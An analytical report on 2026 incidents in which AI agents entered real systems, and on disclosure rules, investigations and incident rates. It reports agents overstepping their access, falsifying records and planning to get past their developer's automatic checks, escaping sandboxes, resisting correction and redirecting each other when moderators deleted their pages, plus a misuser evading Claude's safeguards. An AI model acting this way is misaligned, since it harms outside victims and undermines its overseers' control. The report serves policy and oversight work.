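On 13 October, Singapore's security minister, K. Shanmugam, said that his country and others had asked AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. OpenAI's Chris Lehane replied two days later that the company alerts an organisation as soon as it is confident that something happened, but he didn't commit to a deadline. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* reports him saying that some governments want a thorough analysis before they hear anything, while others want to know at once. He also said that OpenAI's review covered 50 petabytes of data, but conceded that the company should have been much faster.

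OpenAI was slow to find the Medicare case because it had so much to review, but that doesn't explain why it then waited four weeks. An operator can meet both kinds of request by sending a short warning at once and the analysis later. Spending some hours checking logs after a false alarm is better for the victim than leaving a known hole open. First reports will contain mistakes, and operators should say so. OpenAI wrote in its email that there was no evidence the agent had accessed credentials, but Infobae later listed credentials among the things the agent took.

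OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment, published on 16 September, puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", Tom's Hardware reports. Delaying publication makes sense because a public report could lead criminals to a flaw before anyone has fixed it, but that is no reason to delay a private warning to the victim. Victims may also want publication delayed. The security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement.

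How a company classifies an incident can determine who is told about it. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident but the German wiki case as misalignment, for which it said no clear reporting standard existed. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the company had signed one, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task).

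### What the rules require

The rules differ most in who must report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles SB 53 after amendments. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and the code of practice specifies the deadlines. Older breach-notification laws protect personal data, whether a person or an AI agent took it.

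The United States is also preparing a rule for critical infrastructure under a 2022 law, CIRCIA. CISA sent the final version to the White House on 1 October, and officials were still reviewing it on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

| Rule | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US practices 8 to 10 (voluntary) | A control incident; for reports to government, also a near-miss | The organisation training or evaluating the agent | Affected parties, NIST and NSA, and where appropriate the public | No binding deadline; public details "as early as feasible" |
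| SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with model weights; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Large developers | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred |
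| EU rules for general-purpose models | Death, or serious harm to health, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights | The developer of a model with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Breach-notification laws | Someone obtains personal data without permission | The organisation that holds the data | The people affected, a regulator, or both | In California, 30 days to residents; in the EU, 72 hours to the regulator |
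| CIRCIA (pending) | A substantial cyber incident | The company that suffers it | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom |

The National Law Review summarises what the voluntary practices add. Under practice 8, operators notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including systems it only passed through on the way to its target, and give the victims' responders timelines and transcripts. Under practice 9, legal duties take priority over voluntary reports to NIST and NSA. Practice 10 covers publication, for which the lawyers think an independent forensic audit is advisable.

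### Two break-ins under each rule

The Medicare break-in was a control incident. The ARTEX attack on South Korean banks, in which somebody stole personal data, was deliberate misuse. Suppose every rule had been in force and applied where each break-in happened.

| Rule | Would it call for a report on the Medicare break-in? | Would it call for a report on the bank attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Practices 8 to 10 | Yes, though OpenAI could ignore them | No, because a person directed the attack |
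| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No, because nobody was hurt and the damage was small | No, for the same reason |
| EU rules | Probably not | Possibly, if a developer knew that its model was involved and the harm counted as serious |
| Breach-notification laws | No, if OpenAI is right that the agent took no personal data | Yes, from the banks |
| CIRCIA | Probably not, since little of value leaked | Probably, from the banks |

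The laws written for AI are aimed at catastrophes, so they would not have covered at least one of these break-ins and perhaps both. SB 53, for example, defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The older rules would cover the bank attack, but only the voluntary practices clearly cover the Medicare case.

The Hugging Face attack comes closer to SB 53's threshold, because the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The July agents falsified records and planned how to get past OpenAI's automatic checks. But the law only counts deception that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI would struggle to use the exception for tests, because ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception, but it could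 still dispute the risk of catastrophe.

The Medicare agent ran on an internal model, so OpenAI could argue that the EU's AI Act exempts it as research and testing before a model reaches the market. The code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which it says include cyberattacks, but reading a few internal files might not count as serious.

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU rules don't require the developer to tell the victim, even when they apply. Breach-notification laws and CIRCIA require the victim to report the incident, but the time limit starts only when the victim learns of it or has good reason to believe it happened. So a company that hasn't noticed a break-in doesn't have to report it. If the operator doesn't tell anyone either, customers whose data leaked may never find out.

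The pending federal rule might also apply when a developer's agents harm the developer's own systems. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the rule covers larger companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, when something endangers their systems without lawful authority. In June, OpenAI's agents seized one of OpenAI's own systems. Such an incident might be reportable before anyone outside the company is hurt, if a company can be the victim of its own software and the harm is substantial enough.

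Federal officials have tried to close part of this gap without a new statute. On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its account of the false tip, Trump administration officials said they were requiring AI companies to notify affected parties, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. A week later, NIST, NSA and CISA published the same duty as a voluntary practice, so a company that wanted to resist could reasonably question whether it had to comply. Congress is also considering a bill that would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, The Vanguard USA reports, but a hacked company would gain little from it.

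### Whether the US practices leave out victims

The Mitiga executive complains more broadly in TechRadar that the practices set out what AI companies should do but leave their victims exposed. Most of the advice is indeed useless to a victim, because a company that finds someone else's agent on its servers can't pause similar agents or preserve the model's weights.

Practice 8 does exist to help victims. It asks operators to share transcripts, which victims can't get from their own logs. NIST, NSA and CISA also tell operators to give affected outsiders a way to report incidents to them. Potential victims have other guidance, including CISA's alert on offensive frameworks. NIST also plans to study what information organisations should share after AI incidents, according to MeriTalk.

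The complaint is therefore stronger about enforcement than about content. A victim has no right to the transcripts, and an operator has a reason to withhold them, because the victim might use them in a lawsuit. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green note that the practices don't address legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. They advise companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, which protects the company but could slow the sharing recommended in practice 8. But they also expect the practices to become the benchmark for reasonable conduct. If they are right, a company that told its victim nothing might have to justify that in court.

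### Independent investigations

Even a report filed quickly may not explain why an agent broke in, because the operator may not know the reason or may not want to publish it. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that AI companies log all such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them.

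METR wants investigators to establish how an agent's reasoning changed during the incident, whether copies colluded, and whether the agent would have done worse in other circumstances. They should then find out whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned repairs would remove the cause. They would need to rerun the models, interview staff, read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar episodes. In the most thorough investigations, they would also remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. METR's own inquiry in August was much more limited, because OpenAI's terms excluded the causes in training.

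One objection to full investigations is that they could take weeks or months, as METR accepts, and that repeating part of a model's training can be very expensive. METR suggests starting with narrower inquiries so that the basic facts could be published sooner. It would also be sensible to save the expensive experiments for incidents in which the cause is disputed and other developers might have the same problem, rather than retrain a model over a mistyped address.

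Confidentiality is a harder problem. Training data is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and transcripts of a break-in can contain working exploits, live credentials and the victim's files. Investigators can read all this in confidence and publish a summary, but if the company decides what to remove, readers have to trust the company. One alternative is a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after a plane crash and whose reports by law can't be used in lawsuits for damages. A similar body for AI would need staff who understand the models, and many of those people work for the companies it would investigate.

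Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work permanently inside a developer, could begin investigating much sooner. They would already know the systems and might notice an alarm that staff had dismissed, so they could help discover an incident faster as well as explain it afterwards. They would cost money even in years without an incident. They would also depend on the developer for access, and daily contact might make them reluctant to accuse their colleagues. Their contract should therefore specify whom outside the company they may tell without its permission.

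### A shared record of near-misses

Developers can learn from near-misses, in which an agent almost escapes, as well as from actual escapes. NIST's workshop slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish formal reports to a government body from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Near-misses fit the continuous exchange better, because there is no victim to warn and usually no emergency.

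The op-ed in Eurasia Review proposes a short common record that developers could share across borders. It would describe the agent's assignment and tools, what it did beyond the assignment, how the operator detected and contained it, any effect on outsiders, and the conditions for restarting. It would also separate observed behaviour from guesses about the agent's intent. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, already tracks AI incidents and hazards, but it relies on news reports and so misses most of what happens in private tests.

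The author expects companies to object to the cost, and fears that a standard only the largest laboratories could meet would discourage smaller teams from looking for failures. The op-ed suggests common templates and shared test facilities to reduce the burden. Companies could protect secrets by giving technical details to regulators and affected operators, and a summary to the public. Victims often want some details kept private too, and Anthropic withheld the names of organisations in its October report at the request of some of them.

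Regulators would also have to decide how broadly to define a reportable event. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes a proposal for developers to notify government within 24 hours of discovering an incident that threatens national security. It warns that a narrow definition misses threats, while a wide one creates unnecessary work for staff. Covering near-misses requires a wide definition, so reports of them would quickly overload a system built for 24-hour alerts.

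Fear of liability may discourage companies from reporting near-misses more than cost does. A near-miss report is written proof that a company knew its agents could break out. American pilots face a similar problem, and since the 1970s they have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally won't punish an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. AI developers have no comparable protection. It would be harder to justify for a large company than for a pilot, because the company could use it to excuse carelessness it should have corrected. One compromise would be to protect only reports of near-misses that harmed nobody, and only the first report of each kind.

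From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish something similar on a small scale, an anonymized annual summary of the incidents reported under SB 53. The first summary may contain very little, since the law's threshold would have excluded the Medicare break-in.

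## How often each happens and how much harm it has done

By late 2026 there was no shared record of break-ins by AI agents, so every figure depended on who had searched and what they counted. Even so, deliberate misuse has almost certainly done more harm so far, with more known victims and more stolen personal data. Accidents could overtake it, because they become more likely as companies run more agents and leave them unsupervised for longer.

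### Why two published rates differ almost two-thousandfold

Anthropic found that Claude had entered real systems in six of 141,006 test runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12. Both figures can be right because the organisations gave their agents different access and counted different things.

Access probably matters most. The chance of an incident in one run is the chance that the run offers a way onto the internet, multiplied by the chance that the agent misuses it. AISI gave every agent a connection. Anthropic reviewed all the runs in which Claude could have got online, but most of its hacking tests have no connection, so few of those runs may have offered an open one. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 did:

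141,006 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 141 runs with a connection, and 6 ÷ 141 ≈ 4%

AISI's rate is about 8%, so on that assumption the gap shrinks to a factor of two. Anthropic hasn't published the number of runs with a connection.

AISI also used a broader definition, counting any unsanctioned action online, such as using a stray access token, while Anthropic's six cases are all runs in which Claude got into somebody's systems. The rate also depends on the model. At AISI, Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one in five of its runs, while the other six models together misbehaved in one of 79 runs. Anthropic doesn't say how many of its runs used each model. Four of its six cases came from a single test, so they are closer to one repeated mistake than to four separate events.

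Both organisations had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, so missing safeguards don't explain the gap. But their absence is a good reason not to treat either figure as a rate for ordinary use. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did, and most customers don't ask their agents to hack anything. On the other hand, a working agent often has an internet connection and real accounts, and nobody may be reading its transcripts. The rate for ordinary use is probably far lower than 1 in 12, but no developer appears to have published one.

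### What the larger tallies count

Four laboratories have now admitted that their models entered real systems without permission. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta traced their incidents to misconfigured tests, whereas OpenAI's agents had bypassed restrictions. Meta's model changed another company's internal systems after Irregular mistakenly left the model online. AI Central's *The Tireless Threat* reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May after evaluators gave a fictional target a domain name that belonged to a real company. Together with Anthropic's three victims from July, that makes seven companies. The total could be lower because Anthropic and Meta haven't named theirs, so the same company may have been counted twice.

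OpenAI's figures are larger and harder to interpret. The company has notified more than 100 organisations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, but it stresses that a notice doesn't mean its agents reached private information or broke into anything. Asymmetric Security, a digital-forensics company, used only public traces to list 55 organisations whose data OpenAI's agents had accessed between March and September. It warned that the records left by some of the agents' methods were deleted or unreachable, so public evidence can't rule out that the agents also reached sensitive data.

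KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the more than 80 losses of control alleged in California's lawsuit exceed the number outside researchers had found independently. OpenAI had already disclosed 27 of them according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), or 28 according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026). More importantly, outsiders don't know what OpenAI counted as a loss of control. The state says the company hasn't answered its detailed questions about the alleged losses, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

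The largest figure in circulation, "tens of thousands", comes from a single news report. In *Scoop*, published by Axios on 26 September, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Her unnamed sources were referring to cases in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included failed attempts, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most were not known to have caused any harm outside the laboratory.

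Some of these qualifications were dropped in later coverage of the figure. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* described the incidents as possible "security breaches". Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, used the word "toll", which readers associate with casualties, though he quoted the sentence about harm and reasonably asked about the cases it left out.

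A very large number of escape attempts isn't surprising, given how many tests the laboratories run. According to Mills, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments, but Anthropic had given it tasks that it couldn't solve any other way. A million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts, even if all of them failed.

A tally can change by several orders of magnitude depending on what is counted. The Hugging Face attack is one incident with one main victim, but about 700 agents took part, and California counted 17,600 actions by them. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* records the break-ins at three organisations as one incident.

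| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Test runs in which Claude entered real systems | Anthropic's review |
| 10 | Test runs with an unsanctioned action online | AISI's review |
| 55 | Organisations whose data OpenAI's agents accessed | Asymmetric Security, from public traces |
| More than 80 | Losses of control during OpenAI's tests | OpenAI, according to California |
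| More than 100 | Organisations that OpenAI notified | OpenAI, as Reuters reports |
| More than 15,000 | Edits that agents made to one German wiki | Outside researchers, as Fortune reports |
| Tens of thousands | Problematic steps by models of several developers, including failed ones | Unnamed sources of Mills |

Nobody should add these figures together, since several of them overlap.

### Victims, stolen data and money

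| Measure | Control incidents | Deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Known victims | Hugging Face; up to seven companies in misconfigured tests; the 55 organisations on Asymmetric Security's list, with some possible overlap | At least 440 PaperCut installations; at least 162 customer environments in the ConnectWise attack |
| Data taken | Hugging Face's private code and test material; several hundred database rows at one company; internal files from Australia's Medicare portal | Personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean banks; more than 190,000 game logins, of which perhaps 6,000 worked |
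| Money | Investigation and repair; no known theft or ransom | No reliable total; several operators earned little or nothing |

In less than three days, the PaperCut attacker alone compromised several times as many systems as all the known accidents combined. The comparison isn't exact, because the attacker took full control of only 12 networks, and OpenAI's agents got much further into Hugging Face than the attacker got into a typical PaperCut victim's systems. But the bank customers are worse off than the people whose data an AI company's agent read, because a thief has a use for the data. Accidents can still expose private material. OpenAI's agents posted online 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded, and AI Central reports that the company can't tell which users they came from.

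The comparison is weakest on financial losses. The Hugging Face attack occupied the company's security team for two weeks, according to California's complaint as Infobae reports it, but nobody has published what that cost. For misuse, multiplying two figures from IBM's annual surveys would give almost no information about losses from AI agents. One in six data breaches involved AI-based attacks, according to the 2025 survey as reported in TechTarget's *News brief*, but such an attack can be a phishing email that a chatbot helped to write. The average breach cost of $4.99 million in 2026 covers breaches of every kind.

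The year's worst software supply-chain attacks are also hard to classify. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* covers the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic alongside self-spreading malware that compromised more than 170 software packages in May. By comparison, Mythos 5's malicious package ran on 15 systems. The May malware was certainly deliberate, but SC Media doesn't say whether the attackers used AI, so it can't be counted as AI misuse.

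The counts of accidents and of deliberate misuse are both incomplete, for different reasons. Accidents are counted only if operators search their own records, which a few laboratories began to do after the Hugging Face attack. That explains much of the sudden rise in reported accidents. The many companies that only use agents have had less reason to look. News outlets also find a runaway AI more interesting than another data theft, so even minor accidents now get coverage.

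Victims of misuse usually notice a ransom demand, but they may never learn that an AI agent carried out the attack. Careless attackers are also overrepresented in the known cases, and security companies have a commercial reason to publicise whatever they find. A single correction can also change whether an event counts as misuse or an accident, as happened when the attack on RubyGems turned out to have been carried out by OpenAI's agents.

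These biases could change the totals a great deal, but they would reverse the order only if undiscovered accidents far outnumbered undiscovered attacks, and there is no evidence of that yet.

### How each threat grows

Misuse grows with the number of attackers and with how much each of them can do. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that attackers were mostly adding AI to tools they already had (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A year later, people using ARTEX typed in a goal and left the agents to pursue it on their own.

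The price of skilled work is also falling. In mid-October 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to produce 948 working exploits for Linux for about $1,280 each, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* reports. In June, an earlier model had produced just over 24. Criminals can't use the new model, and the exploits help only someone who already has an account on the target machine. But a criminal with a comparable model could presumably do the same for a similar price.

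According to the same article, Google counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. The increase doesn't necessarily favour attackers, because it partly reflects defenders' own use of AI, and defenders can patch a flaw once they know about it. But PaperCut's customers had only four days to apply the fix, and with twice as many disclosures, defenders must hurry to patch a flaw before attackers exploit it twice as often.

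Control incidents depend on how many agents are running, how long each one works and how much it can reach. Length matters even if an agent never becomes more reckless. Suppose that an agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking its limits in any given hour. Over 100 hours, the chance that it does so at least once is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

The real risk may rise faster than that, because an agent tries the permitted routes first and turns to others when those fail. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a potentially impossible task and plenty of time and computing budget. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, told ITPro that an agent is unlikely to commit a crime in the background of an ordinary chat, but the risk goes up "dramatically" when someone gives it a long, difficult task and walks away. So far, laboratories have mostly set such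 tasks, but businesses are starting to as well.

Accidents can also arrive in clusters. If 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of an agent causing an accident in a given year, and those chances are independent, a typical year will have about ten accidents. If all the companies instead use the same model, and a single flaw in it has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident at every company, the average is still ten a year, but about 99 years in 100 will have no accidents and the other will have 1,000. A few years without accidents would therefore be weak evidence of safety. The real situation is somewhere between these extremes, since companies use different models and give their agents different access.

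Deliberate attacks can also cluster, because many victims run the same vulnerable software. But an attacker has to find the shared flaw and choose to use it, while a flaw in a popular model would already be present wherever that model was in use.

### Which threat should come first

One reason to put misuse first is that it has already harmed people who had nothing to do with AI. Another is that attackers adapt. One ARTEX operator changed models when Claude's safeguards got in his way, and others will look for a way around whatever replaces those safeguards. When a test is badly configured, no attacker is working to defeat the repair. Mills found that researchers agree on simple fixes that would avoid part of what went wrong at Hugging Face, and that some people at OpenAI regard the attack as a one-off. They may be right about its severity, since OpenAI still calls it the worst case it has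 found. But the behaviour was not a one-off, because the company's agents had also entered the Medicare portal and attacked RubyGems.

People who would put control incidents first are more concerned with where the technology is going. OpenAI's technical report calls the July attack the first known case of "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization", as quoted by CyberScoop, and describes the agents' abilities as a critical shift. Models have become more capable since then. A victim can bargain with an extortionist, and the police can arrest him, but a victim has nothing to offer an agent that is carrying out a task.

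Telling an agent that it is making a mistake may not stop it. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's review of the AISI incident found Mythos 5 very hard to turn away from its attack, even after it was told that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people.

Agents might also persist after someone tries to stop them. Fortune reports that when moderators of the German wiki began deleting the agents' pages, one agent directed the others to a backup page. The activity ended abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, which suggests that the operator could still end it. No laboratory has yet reported agents that survived a shutdown, so the argument that agents will persist is still a prediction.

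The dispute is over how likely a much larger accident is. If misuse of agents costs $1 billion a year, a $100 billion accident would have the same expected annual cost at a probability of 1% a year, and a tenth of that at 0.1%. One year of incidents is too little data to show which probability is closer to the truth. Until there is better evidence, potential victims have good reason to plan mainly for criminals, particularly as most of the same defences also work against accidents by agents. Developers should give priority to control incidents involving their own agents, because nobody else can prevent them.

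The first step towards better evidence would be to measure how often incidents happen in ordinary use. Developers could have reviewers check a random sample of customers' agent runs, with suitable privacy protections, instead of searching for known patterns. If reviewers find no incident in *n* random runs, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they would need three million runs without an incident, and a reviewer that reliably recognises incidents.

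The most useful figure for misuse would be the share of investigated breaches in which an agent carried out the intrusion, defined the same way each year and reported with the victims' losses. Accidents and misuse should be counted in the same unit, such as organisations whose systems an agent entered without permission. Accidents would be overtaking attacks if their count grew faster than the hours agents work, or if a single fault began to produce dozens of victims.

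Some of the data on accidents may come soon. OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. These assessments could show whether agents in training stray less often than they did in July, but they won't show how often customers' agents stray, because they concern OpenAI's own laboratories.
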